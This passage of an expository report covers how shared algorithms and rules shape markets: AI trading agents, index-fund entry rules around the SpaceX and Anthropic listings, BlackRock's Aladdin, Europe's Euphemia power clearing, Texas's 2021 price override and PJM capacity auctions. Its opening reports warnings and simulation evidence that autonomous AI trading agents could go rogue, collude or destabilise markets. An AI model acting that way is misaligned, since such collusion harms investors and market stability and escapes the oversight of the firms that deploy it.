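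In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that traders expect it to be some time before AI agents trade, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, although their employers also worry about agents going rogue. Competition can quickly weaken this caution. If one firm's agents earn more for a year without an accident, its rivals will struggle to explain to clients why their own agents do not trade.

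Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech at the University of Exeter in 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*, on how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He worried about deep-learning models that behave unpredictably and programs that maximise profit without limits and so learn to collude or destabilise markets. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as something to watch, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

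By November 2026 Hall's emphasis had shifted to autonomous trading agents. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports his warning that they could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the whole committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Hall's later position is compatible with his earlier one, which concerned what AI was doing rather than what it could do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations support the warning about collusion. The evidence for the warning about volatility is weaker, because the experiments disagree and none of them measured volatility in a real market.

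Firms have gone much further in relying on shared suppliers than in giving AI systems autonomy. Third parties now provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms consider highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships reported in the survey. Only 24% of respondents said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网. Human approval gives limited protection against a shared fault, because if one supplier's faulty update makes several banks' risk systems underestimate the same danger, the traders who approve each decision will be looking at the same wrong number. Only about half of the firms in the full survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, as DIGIT notes, and even those firms would not see that their competitors had made the same mistake.

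## Index rules and shared risk software in long-term investment

An index fund follows a simpler rule than any of these trading programs, and it may hold the same shares for decades. An index provider, such as Nasdaq, FTSE Russell or S&P Dow Jones Indices, publishes a list of shares, the weight of each and the conditions for joining. The fund buys whatever is on the list, which economists call passive investing. Such funds are cheap to run because nobody there judges whether a share is worth its price. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), more than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange.

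### How a capitalisation-weighted index works

Most large indices weight companies by market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose an index contains three companies worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. Their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, so funds that track the index with $50 billion in total hold $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion of the three. If the largest company's share price doubles and the other prices stay the same, its weight rises to 75%. The funds' holding in it doubles to $60 billion out of $80 billion, which is also 75%, so they don't need to trade. But 75 cents of each new dollar invested in the funds now goes to the largest company, up from 60 cents.

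If a fourth company, worth $250 billion, joins with the older companies at their original prices, it makes up a fifth of the enlarged index. The funds have to buy it because their investors pay them to match the index, and a fund that left it out would earn a different return. Together they need $10 billion of the new shares. No new savings have arrived, so they sell a fifth of their holdings in the three older companies, or $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion. The newcomer's price affects only the size of the order. If enthusiasm had pushed its value to $500 billion, the funds would have bought almost $17 billion.

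A further problem arises when few of the newcomer's shares are for sale. Founders and early investors usually keep most of a company after it lists, and the rest is its free float. If the float is 10%, only $25 billion of the new company's shares are available to trade, and the funds need to buy 40% of them.

### New entry rules for very large companies

Until 2026, the Nasdaq-100 required a company to have a float of at least 10%, and above that level it counted the company's full listed value. New companies usually joined at the annual reshuffle in December, unless a place became free earlier. With SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to list, Nasdaq (2026) proposed a "fast entry" rule in February. A new company that ranked among the 40 largest in the index, which then meant a value of about $100 billion, would join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq also proposed to drop the 10% minimum and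 to count a company with a small float at five times the value of that float.

Asset managers mostly supported the plan. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical words, that it could send passive money into unproven or overvalued shares. Nasdaq (2026) adopted the rules from 1 May but cut the multiple from five to three. In the example above, the newcomer would count as $75 billion instead of $250 billion, and the funds would buy about $3.5 billion, or 14% of the float. The rules make entry easier but reduce some companies' weights, though news reports generally described them as looser. A company with a float just above 10% now enters sooner but with a much smaller weight, while one with a 5% float, which the old rule excluded, now gets in.

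The other two providers considered similar changes and reached different decisions. FTSE Russell (2026) introduced fast entry to its Russell US indices on 26 May, and explained in *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) that its clients had asked for a review. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed in April to shorten the waiting period for the S&P 500 to six months, but in June it kept the existing entry rules. Its index committee said that size alone did not justify an exception. S&P did ease the float rule for its total-market indices, which are meant to include almost the whole market.

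| Index | Earliest entry for a very large new listing | Treatment of a small float |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | after 15 trading days | counts at three times the float |
| Russell US indices | after 5 trading days | below 5% allowed if locked-up shares will meet the minimum within 12 months |
| S&P 500 | after 12 months, and only if profitable | at least 10% required |

So private companies made these decisions, after consulting mainly their own customers. Nasdaq also has a commercial interest, because it runs the exchange as well as the index. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that some companies have moved their listing to Nasdaq for the prospect of a place in the index. Nasdaq's stated reason could still be true, because an index of the largest companies is a poor measure of the market if it leaves out one of the largest for half a year.

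SpaceX was the first big test of the new rules. It began trading on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, and JPMorgan estimated that index funds would buy $4.3 billion of its shares, as Birmingham Star's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost* reported. That is small for a company worth more than $2 trillion. Quartz (2026) explained that Nasdaq based the company's index weight on only three times its small float. Under the old rules, SpaceX might have waited until December, so the change brought these purchases forward by up to five and a half months. SpaceX would have failed the S&P 500's profit test even without that index's waiting period, because it had lost $4.9 billion the year before.

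Anthropic began trading on 19 November and is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, in the annual reshuffle. JPMorgan expects funds that track the index to buy $12.7 billion of its shares, according to 金融界's *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (2026), while Inquisitr cites about $6 billion. With $800 billion following the index, these forecasts imply that Anthropic would make up about 1.6% or 0.75% of it. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reports that the bank Berenberg forecast more than $19 billion of purchases across all major indices in the first month, and that the research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering.

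These figures all measure total purchases, most of which the funds would have made eventually under the old rules. The rule change has a smaller effect, mainly causing funds to buy earlier. This can still matter to a new company, because few shares are available at that point and few people have had time to work out what the business is worth.

### How much a dollar of buying moves the market

Whether such purchases affect prices depends on how readily other investors sell. In textbook models, well-informed investors sell once a price rises above what they think the shares are worth, so even a large purchase barely moves it. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that few investors respond this way to the price of the market as a whole. The paper calls this the inelastic markets hypothesis and estimates that each dollar moved into shares, for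 example from bonds, raises the total value of the stock market by about $5.

Fixed mandates are one reason money flowing into shares can raise the market's value by more than the amount invested. Suppose a single fund owns all the shares in a market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and must keep 80% of its money in shares. A saver puts in another dollar. The fund tries to spend 80 cents of it on shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until the shares are worth four times the bonds and cash, or 4 × $21 = $84. The market's value has risen by $4, which is $5 for each dollar the fund tried to spend on shares.

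Measuring this is difficult because good news raises prices and makes people want to buy at the same time. Gabaix and Koijen use records of how much of the US stock market each broad group of investors owns, and compare the size-weighted average of changes in the groups' demand with the simple average. Suppose three groups own 70%, 20% and 10% of the market. If good news makes all three want 1% more shares, both averages are 1% and the difference is zero. If only the largest group wants 3% more, for reasons of its own, the weighted average is 2.1% and the simple one is 1%. The difference isolates demand that did not come from general news, and Gabaix and Koijen estimate its effect from the price changes that accompany it. By this estimate, investors as a whole reduce their holdings by only 1% when prices rise by 5%. This is an elasticity of −0.2, and the $5 is the reciprocal of 0.2.

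The method assumes that what remains after the subtraction is independent of the news. If large investors react more strongly than small ones to the same announcement, some of the announcement's effect stays in the difference and looks like the effect of buying. Gabaix and Koijen use statistical controls to remove such common influences, but they can only remove those that are detectable in the data. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) reconstructs their data and allows different groups to respond differently to prices. It estimates an elasticity of −0.05, which by the same arithmetic means $20 for each dollar. This supports the claim that markets are inelastic but undermines confidence in the size of the effect, since a reasonable change in method made it four times as large.

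The theory of how orders move prices provides a different kind of evidence. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, Bouchaud (2021) calculates that a dollar spent on a company's shares should raise the company's market value by an amount of the order of a dollar, and by more if the share is volatile or trades little. That could mean $1 or $5, and the calculation applies to single companies as well as the market. The conventional rule from the debate over the 1987 crash also implies that each dollar spent adds a dollar of value. The effect therefore seems to be well above the textbook value of almost nothing, but its size is uncertain by a factor of several.

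Much of the growth of index funds has also come from savers who left active funds, whose managers choose which shares to buy. That money was already in the stock market, so the multiplier does not apply to it straightforwardly.

### Why the largest companies gain most

*Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, by Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, explains why a fund that buys every share in proportion to its value does not raise all prices by the same percentage. The argument concerns the investors selling to the fund, who must be willing to hold less of a company as its price rises.

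An active manager who thinks a company with a 7% weight in the index is overpriced might hold only 2%. If the share then rises by 40%, the manager's fund falls about 2 percentage points behind the index, which may be enough to lose clients. Leaving out a company with a 0.05% weight would put the fund only 0.02 points behind after the same rise. Diversification cannot remove the risk of betting against a very large company, so fewer investors do it, and passive buying pushes the price up further. The higher price also makes the company's swings larger in dollars. Some investors who had bet against it then give up and buy, which raises the price again.

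The effect is strongest for large companies that are already overpriced, and in the model the whole market can rise even when savers only switch from active to passive funds. Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng found the predicted pattern in the S&P 500, where the largest companies had the highest returns and the largest increases in volatility after money flowed into funds tracking the index. Savers may instead have favoured index funds in periods when large technology companies were about to do well for other reasons, which is hard to rule out. Even so, the asymmetry in the theory is real and gives a reason to expect drift towards large companies.

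### How far other investors offset the effect

If index rules strongly affect prices, a company's shares should jump when it joins an index, but that jump has become much smaller. Greenwood and Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s and by less than 1% in the 2010s, although far more money followed the index by then. This is partly because many newcomers now move up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell the shares as S&P 500 funds buy them. Traders have also become better at predicting additions and at holding shares ready for the funds.

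SpaceX's entry into the Russell indices fits this pattern. On 26 June, the last trading day before it joined, about $19 billion of its shares were traded, almost half of them in the final minutes, and the price rose by 0.15%, according to Randewich's *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*. The purchases may still have affected the price, since traders had known about them for weeks and could have raised it earlier.

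The finding does not refute Gabaix and Koijen either. An investor who thinks one share has become too expensive can sell it and buy a similar one, but the stock market as a whole has no close substitute. A change in which shares an index includes can therefore have little effect on prices, even while prices remain sensitive to the total amount of money coming in. A giant new listing may also differ from the typical addition that Greenwood and Sammon studied, because no funds tracking a smaller index own it and have to sell, and much of its stock is locked up.

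In *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche found that when some investors become passive, the remaining active ones trade more aggressively, but this makes up for only about two-thirds of the lost responsiveness to price. They estimate that twenty years of growth in passive investing made demand for individual shares about 11% less responsive to price. This modest effect is hard to reconcile with claims that index funds have broken the market, but it does mean that correcting each pricing mistake now takes somewhat more money.

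### From share prices to what gets built

A company receives nothing when an index fund buys its shares from another investor. It benefits only if the buying raises its share price and so lets it issue shares on better terms to raise money, buy other companies or pay its staff. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year for its owners and is worth $100 billion, so investors accept a 5% return. If index buying raises its value to $105 billion, that return falls to about 4.76%, and a factory that would earn 4.9% becomes worth financing with new shares. The effect is small, but it applies to every project the company considers for as long as the higher price lasts.

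How long the effect on share prices lasts is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes earlier work by Coval and Stafford, who found that when funds faced heavy withdrawals, the shares they held in common fell and later recovered. Such a temporary dip should have little influence on investment in a factory with a life of thirty years. Index funds, by contrast, keep a company's shares for as long as it stays in the index, but this lasting demand does not guarantee a lasting effect on the price.

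There is better evidence that companies respond to price changes that last. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, found that investment by the companies most dependent on new equity was nearly three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent. This suggests that an index rule would most affect young companies that spend more than they earn, and may hardly affect established ones. Gormsen and Huber, in *Corporate Discount Rates*, found that the returns managers say they require of new projects follow the cost of capital only loosely. A change of a quarter of a percentage point in the cost of capital could easily leave those required returns unchanged.

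In *The Benchmark Inclusion Subsidy*, Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues show that when investors judge fund managers against an index, a company in the index should accept projects that an identical company outside it would reject. This result is theoretical, and it remains to be shown that a change in index rules has altered what a sector built. Showing that would require separating the effect of the rule change from everything else that affects investment at the same time.

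Recent movements in Anthropic's share price show how hard that would be. By 3 December the price had risen nearly 50% from its lowest close, and MarketWatch put the company's value at $1.58 trillion, so the rise had added roughly $500 billion within days. JPMorgan forecast $12.7 billion in index purchases. Even with a multiplier of 5, which is high for a single stock, those purchases would account for about $64 billion of the rise. Investors' changing beliefs about AI explain most of the rest, and those beliefs probably affect what the AI sector can build far more than any index entry rule does.

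The index rule is more likely than changing beliefs to cause drift, though, because it pushes in the same direction every month. Optimism about a company can reverse in a week, while a retirement saver's standing order keeps buying the companies in the index in proportion to their size for forty years. An effect too small to see in any one year's investment could still be important by the end.

### Aladdin and common risk models

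Active managers, who are supposed to correct these effects, also share tools. The best known is Aladdin, a system that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built for its own use and sells to other investors, including some competitors. Aladdin records what a client owns, helps process trades and checks them against the client's rules. To estimate risk, it calculates how much the value of each holding would change if interest rates, share prices, exchange rates or borrowers' creditworthiness changed. It then combines these estimates to show how much the whole portfolio could lose in ordinary conditions or in a chosen scenario, such as a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

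In February 2020, the Financial Times counted $21.6 trillion in assets on BlackRock's Aladdin platform, from only about a third of its 240 clients. That figure is almost seven years old, and rising markets alone would make today's total larger. Aladdin analyses these assets, but BlackRock has no authority over most of them.

*The monolith and the markets*, an article in The Economist in 2013, set out the worry that investors who see risk through the same model may all act alike in a crisis. The mechanism depends on risk limits. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the simplest assumptions it equals

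2.33 × daily volatility × value of the portfolio,

where volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement. A $1 billion fund with a volatility of 1% has a value at risk of $23.3 million. Suppose that its limit is $25 million. If volatility rises to 1.5%, the measure jumps to about $35 million, and the fund must sell $285 million of its holdings to get back under the limit. Funds with the same model and similar limits have to sell on the same day. Their sales make prices swing more, which raises the measured volatility and forces further sales. This is the loop of 1987 with volatility in place of the price level, and it is also a form of algorithmic monoculture.

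BlackRock has long replied that Aladdin provides information and does not tell anyone what to trade. Clients choose their own assumptions, scenarios and limits, and they have different aims. An insurer that must pay claims in twenty years can hold a bond through a fall that would force a hedge fund to sell. The reply has merit because even small differences in settings matter. If half of the funds in the example measured volatility over the past month and half over the past year, those using the yearly measure would sell much later and might be able to buy from the others.

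Risk software can effectively settle a decision when a client has written its output into a binding limit. A manager whose mandate sets a maximum value at risk may disagree with the software's number and still have to sell. Whether shared software poses a serious risk of funds trading alike would depend on how often this happens and how many clients keep the standard settings. The most informative test would compare funds with the same investment style but different risk software, to see whether users of BlackRock's Aladdin trade more alike in a crisis. The necessary records belong to BlackRock and its clients, which is one reason regulators' access to critical suppliers matters.

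Shared risk models could also cause drift, although this argument has received less attention and rests on reasoning alone. The same $25 million limit allows a fund to hold about $1.1 billion of an asset with a volatility of 1%, but more than $2.1 billion if the model puts the volatility at 0.5%. Loans that rarely trade often appear to have low volatility because their recorded prices seldom move. If a widely used model does not correct for this, many investors can lend more to the same kind of borrower without breaching their limits. Those borrowers can then refinance easily, few of them default, and the next year's data appear to confirm that the loans were safe. BlackRock's reply is weaker here, because clients with different aims and limits would still all be lending more to the sector whose risk the model had underestimated.

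## Electricity markets cleared by an optimisation program

Index rules and risk software indirectly influence what gets built, through share prices and limits on investors. In most large wholesale electricity markets, a program openly determines which power stations should run and what price they receive, based on their offers and buyers' bids. This calculation is called market clearing. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment and each line can carry only so much power, so traders could hardly coordinate the stations by negotiating in pairs.

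These programs follow public rules that regulators approve, and independent monitors check the results. Electricity markets are therefore a good test of whether openness prevents drift or only makes it easier to notice.

### How the program sets a price

In its simplest form, the program chooses the output of every power station so as to

minimise c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + … + cₙqₙ,

where qᵢ is the output of station i in megawatts (MW) and cᵢ is the price its owner asks for each megawatt-hour (MWh). This total cost is the objective function. The solution must satisfy these conditions:

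- In each zone z, local output plus net imports equals demand, D_z.
- The flow f on each line stays within the line's limit F, so −F ≤ f ≤ F.
- No station exceeds its capacity Kᵢ, so 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Kᵢ.

The price in a zone is the cost of serving one more unit of demand there. If C* is the lowest achievable total cost, the price is ∂C*/∂D_z, the rate at which C* rises with the zone's demand, D_z.

Suppose zone A has 300 MW of capacity offered at €20 per MWh and demand of 50 MW. Zone B has a local plant offered at €80 and demand of 150 MW, and the line between them carries 80 MW. The program uses the cheaper power first. A's stations produce 130 MW, of which 50 MW stays in A and 80 MW fills the line. B's plant supplies the other 70 MW, and the total cost is €8,200 an hour. The program sets each zone's price at the cost of meeting one more megawatt of demand there, which is €20 in A, where 170 MW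 is unused, and €80 in B, because the line is full.

Buyers pay 50 × €20 + 150 × €80 = €13,000 an hour, while the power stations receive €8,200. The remaining €4,800 is the 80 MW on the line multiplied by the €60 difference in price. Economists call it congestion rent, and in Europe it mostly goes to the grid operators.

Investors can use these prices to decide where to build. A new station in A would compete with idle plants for €20 per MWh. A station in B that can produce for €50 would earn €30 on each MWh. An extra megawatt of line would save €60 an hour, or about €526,000 a year if every hour were like this one. But the prices indicate the value of small additions only. If someone doubles the line to 160 MW, A can supply all of B's demand, B's price falls to €20, and the local plant closes. The congestion rent also disappears, so the new line earns nothing. When several investors respond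 to the same price gap at once, they can easily build too much.

The program also takes the offers as given. When the line is full, B needs 70 MW from its only plant, so the owner could ask for €200 instead of €80 and the plant would still run. A good result therefore depends on competition between owners or on somebody checking their offers.

### Europe's Euphemia

A program called Euphemia clears Europe's market for next-day electricity. N-SIDE, which developed it for the power exchanges, says 27 countries use it daily. Traders submit their orders by noon, and Euphemia matches them across borders. According to *Computational algorithm EUPHEMIA*, a page by the Czech market operator OTE, the program maximises "social welfare", the sum of consumer surplus, supplier surplus and congestion rent. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay,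 and supplier surplus is the difference between what sellers receive and the least they would have accepted. If demand is fixed, maximising this sum is the same as minimising cost.

The problem is harder with real orders because some power stations cannot run at half strength and so submit all-or-nothing "block" orders. Suppose a zone needs 100 MW. One plant offers up to 60 MW at €20, another offers a block of exactly 50 MW at €40, and a third offers up to 100 MW at €70. The cheapest solution takes 50 MW from each of the first two, at a total of €3,000 an hour. But the first plant then has 10 MW to spare, so one more megawatt costs €20, and at that price the block loses money. Euphemia does not accept blocks at a loss, so it uses the third plant instead, which raises the total to €4,000 and the price to €70. The block is left out even though its owner would have been willing to run at that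 price.

This design choice affects who gets paid. Some American markets instead accept the block and compensate its owner separately, which lowers the cost but makes the published price a less complete guide for investors. Because Euphemia handles many thousands of orders, it also has to stop after a set time and use the best solution it has found.

### The partial decoupling of 25 June 2024

The most serious recent failure happened outside the optimisation, in the trading system of EPEX SPOT, a large exchange. Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), the joint operation of exchanges and grid operators that uses Euphemia, published an official report a month later. According to SDAC (2024), an upgrade at 10:08 made the trading system unavailable to customers. Staff switched off the upgrade, but traders still had trouble connecting. The exchanges kept their order books open for an extra 20 minutes,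 which did not help. EPEX SPOT's orders had not arrived by the 13:05 deadline, and Euphemia cleared the market without them.

EPEX SPOT then held separate auctions for France, Germany and Luxembourg, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland. The line capacity between these countries went to the exchanges still in the joint calculation, so each separate auction had to balance supply and demand within its own zone. In the worked example, this would be like cutting the line to B so that its local plant had to serve everyone there. Prices on EPEX SPOT were €489.08 per MWh higher in Germany than in France (Molteni, 2024, *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue*), and the German price passed €2,000 in one morning hour. The same zone now had two prices for the same hour, and EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) acknowledged that they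 diverged significantly, especially in Germany and Austria.

Trading on the cables between the Nordic countries and the continent shows how much the program normally does. Traders could buy capacity in emergency auctions, but these started late because the first messages named the wrong cables. According to SDAC, traders bought 525 MW of capacity from western Denmark to Germany for every hour of the next day but scheduled power in only four of those hours. Nordic prices were not published until 17:40, so most buyers probably could not tell whether using the cable would be profitable.

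The grid stayed secure, and this was only the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily sessions since 2014. But the financial effects spread further than the physical ones. The futures exchange EEX settles its contracts against day-ahead prices, and the divergence led EEX (2024) to review its benchmarks.

Afterwards EPEX SPOT improved its customers' connections, and the exchanges and grid operators revised some of their emergency messages and planned more training. MNI reported further proposals from EPEX SPOT's exchange council, including keeping markets coupled for as long as possible and strengthening the fallback auctions. The connections between systems have remained a weak point. On 7 October 2025, results came an hour late because one exchange's system had received unexpected negative quantities, according to MCSC's *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025). Traders received a warning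 of a full decoupling a few minutes before the session finished. Tests of the optimisation alone could easily have missed both faults.

### Texas overrides its price formula

In June 2024 the program ran on incomplete data. In Texas in February 2021, officials decided that the program's prices were wrong even though it had run as designed.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, adds a scarcity payment to the price when spare capacity runs low. In simplified form,

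price = c + p × ($9,000 − c),

where c is the cost of the next unit of power and p is the estimated probability that reserves will run out. The $9,000 per MWh was the price cap, which stood for the value of avoiding a blackout. If c is $50 and p is 13%, the price is about $1,200.

During a severe freeze, power stations and gas supplies failed, and ERCOT ordered blackouts that left millions of people without electricity. The blackouts reduced the demand the program had to serve, so reserves looked healthier and p fell. Prices at times dropped to about $1,200 during the blackouts. On 15 and 16 February the Public Utility Commission of Texas ordered ERCOT to hold the price at $9,000 as long as it was cutting customers off. The commission reasoned that scarcity is greatest when customers are losing power, so the price should be at its highest then.

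The reasoning behind the order follows from the market's own design, since a formula that counts a blackout as an easing of the shortage measures the shortage incorrectly. But the order could do little good in practice, because raising the price from $1,200 to $9,000 could not restart frozen wells and turbines. The higher price may still have kept some plants running and led some factories to stay shut.

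The dispute over cost is mostly about when the override ended. ERCOT stopped ordering blackouts late on 17 February but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of 19 February. Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, estimated that those 32 or so hours added $16 billion in charges. Many companies were both buyers and sellers, and later estimates put the net transfer between companies at a few billion dollars. ERCOT argued that the emergency had not ended and that the high price helped prevent further blackouts. The commission declined to reprice the hours, partly because companies had already settled contracts using those prices.

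The week left Brazos Electric, the state's largest power cooperative, with bills of roughly $2 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy. A state appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the orders in 2024. The commission has since cut the price cap to $5,000. Regulators often treat a human override as the remedy for a bad algorithm. This override took effect within a day, but its weakness was that nobody had decided in advance how it would end.

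### Paying for capacity in PJM

Hourly prices affect investment over many years. Some markets give investors an earlier signal through a separate auction that pays power stations to be available at a future date. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and normally holds its auction three years ahead. An optimisation program picks the cheapest offers, and all successful sellers receive the same price per megawatt per day. At $100, a plant with 500 MW of credited capacity receives about $18 million a year on top of what it earns from selling electricity.

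No customer bids in this auction directly. PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf, and its shape sets how strongly the price reacts to a shortage. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a study by New Jersey's utility regulator, give the three points that define the curve:

| Capacity, as a share of the requirement | Price |
|---|---|
| 99% | the maximum |
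| 101.5% | half the maximum |
| 106% | zero |

The maximum depends on the estimated cost of building a new gas turbine, minus most of what the turbine would earn from selling energy.

The curve is steep. Suppose the maximum price is $600 and power stations offer 101.5% of the required capacity, so the price is $300. If a new forecast raises the requirement by 1%, the same stations cover only about 100.5% of it, and the price rises to $420. Everyone's bill goes up by 40%, although no one has used more electricity yet.

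Payments also depend on how much credit PJM gives each type of plant, because a solar farm or a gas plant with frozen pipes may not be available when the grid most needs it. PJM simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and breakdowns, and credits each type according to how much it helps in the worst hours. An eight-hour battery received a credit of 62% for 2026/27 and 70% for 2027/28. At the later year's price, that increase is worth almost $1 million a year to an unchanged 100 MW battery.

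Lahvis and colleagues describe a dispute about which historical data the simulation should use. Many gas plants failed in the winter storms of 2014 and 2022. PJM's market monitor, the independent firm Monitoring Analytics, argues that the grid is now run more cautiously, so those failures are a poor guide. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that the problem has gone away. The choice is a judgement that more simulation cannot settle, and it moves large sums between gas plants and their competitors.

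In the July 2026 auction, gas plants' credited capacity rose by 5,639 MW, mainly because of higher credits, conversions from coal and the return of plants that had missed the previous auction. PJM (2026) reported only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades across the region. A revised setting can therefore change measured supply by more than several years of construction would at that rate.

### Prices from 2018/19 to 2028/29

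PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists, for each auction, the price for most of the region, the reserve of capacity above peak demand that PJM wanted, and the reserve it obtained. Each delivery year runs from June to May.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Target reserve | Reserve obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | 16.0% | 22.4% |
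| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 15.5% | 23.3% |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% |

PJM changed its crediting method for 2025/26, so reserves before and after that year are not strictly comparable. The pattern still looks like a slow feedback loop. Ample capacity pushed the price down to $28.92 per megawatt per day, well below the roughly $130 that the market monitor estimates a typical gas turbine needs to justify staying open. Energy sales cover part of that amount, but at such prices few owners build new plants and some retire old ones. When demand forecasts then rose, the price increased more than ninefold in a single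 auction.

PJM projected that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, and it attributes about 30 of those to data centres. The market monitor recalculated past auctions without the large new loads. Lahvis and colleagues report that, for 2026/27, including those loads raised the total bill by 82% but the capacity purchased by only 0.7%. The monitor told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total in the July 2026 auction, and for 46% of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions.

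The curve is steep, so removing any one of several causes would have lowered the price sharply. A similar calculation for retired coal plants or the new crediting method might also produce a large share of the same bill, and the shares could add up to more than 100%. The monitor's figures are good evidence that data centres mattered a great deal, but they are not a breakdown of the bill by cause.

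Much of this demand is still a forecast. Utilities tell PJM which large projects they expect, and PJM checks these projects and adjusts its forecast. For summer 2025, large loads in the Chicago and northern Virginia utility areas were 14% and 12% above forecast, while in three other areas the expected increases did not occur. PJM has since tightened its rules and counts a project as firm only if it is at least 50 MW and backed by financial and contractual commitments. If PJM overestimates demand, customers pay for plants they don't need, while underestimating it risks blackouts.

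### The price cap and its effects

The cap began as a political settlement. In December 2024 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in most of the country, that the auction produced unfair prices. In April 2025 FERC accepted a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for two auctions, and in April 2026 it extended both for two more auctions.

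PJM has estimated what the three capped auctions would have produced without these limits. The price for most of the region would have been $388.57, $529.80 and then $554.72. In the third auction, customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 MW of extra capacity. The case for the cap is not as strong as these figures make it look, because the simulation reuses the offers that owners made when they knew about the cap. It also cannot include plants that nobody proposed because the price was too low.

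The dispute is mainly about whether a higher price would bring in new plants. The cap is about half of the $663 per MW-day that PJM calculates a new gas turbine needs in its first year, though energy sales would provide some of that. Builders also face long waits for turbines, permits and grid connections. A new gas plant can take five years or more, and PJM held its last two auctions only about two years before the capacity was needed, so the weak response so far is little evidence of what a lasting high price would achieve. But each auction guarantees a price for only one year, and a plant has to earn money for decades.

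High prices in the meantime go mainly to plants that already exist. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that new supply would receive only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033. PJM describes a "credibility trap", in which high prices are needed to attract builders but provoke politicians to intervene, and expecting that intervention deters builders. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive called this an "intervention doom loop". Governors and regulators are therefore part of the feedback loop, along with the program.

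Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports that PJM planned to fill the gap with a one-off purchase from new power plants, but FERC approved only part of the plan in September 2026 and PJM postponed the purchase. The next regular auction, for 2029/30, has a cap of $337.83. The cap rose because PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lowered the gas turbine's credit from 79% to 76%. The cap is calculated by dividing an underlying limit of $256.75 per megawatt of physical capacity by this credit, so the politicians' cap rises when the simulation produces a smaller credit.

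In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay that auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Advocates from five states then took the request to FERC, which had not ruled two days before bidding was due to open on 9 December (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits*).

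PJM's auctions are an example of drift that happens in public. Everyone involved can see the curve, the credits and the forecast, and they openly debate each one. Still, nobody chose very low prices followed by a shortage, and the debate has so far led to few new plants.

### Batteries that bid for themselves

Clearing programs follow published rules, but bidders increasingly use their own software. Australia's eastern grid is an early example, because it has many large batteries and its market clears every five minutes. Battery owners divide their capacity among ten price bands the day before and can move it between bands until shortly before each interval. Prices can range from −A$1,000 to more than A$20,000 per MWh. A human trader could not revise offers well at that pace all day, so owners use automated bidding programs, such as Tesla's Autobidder, which has run the Hornsdale battery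 in South Australia.

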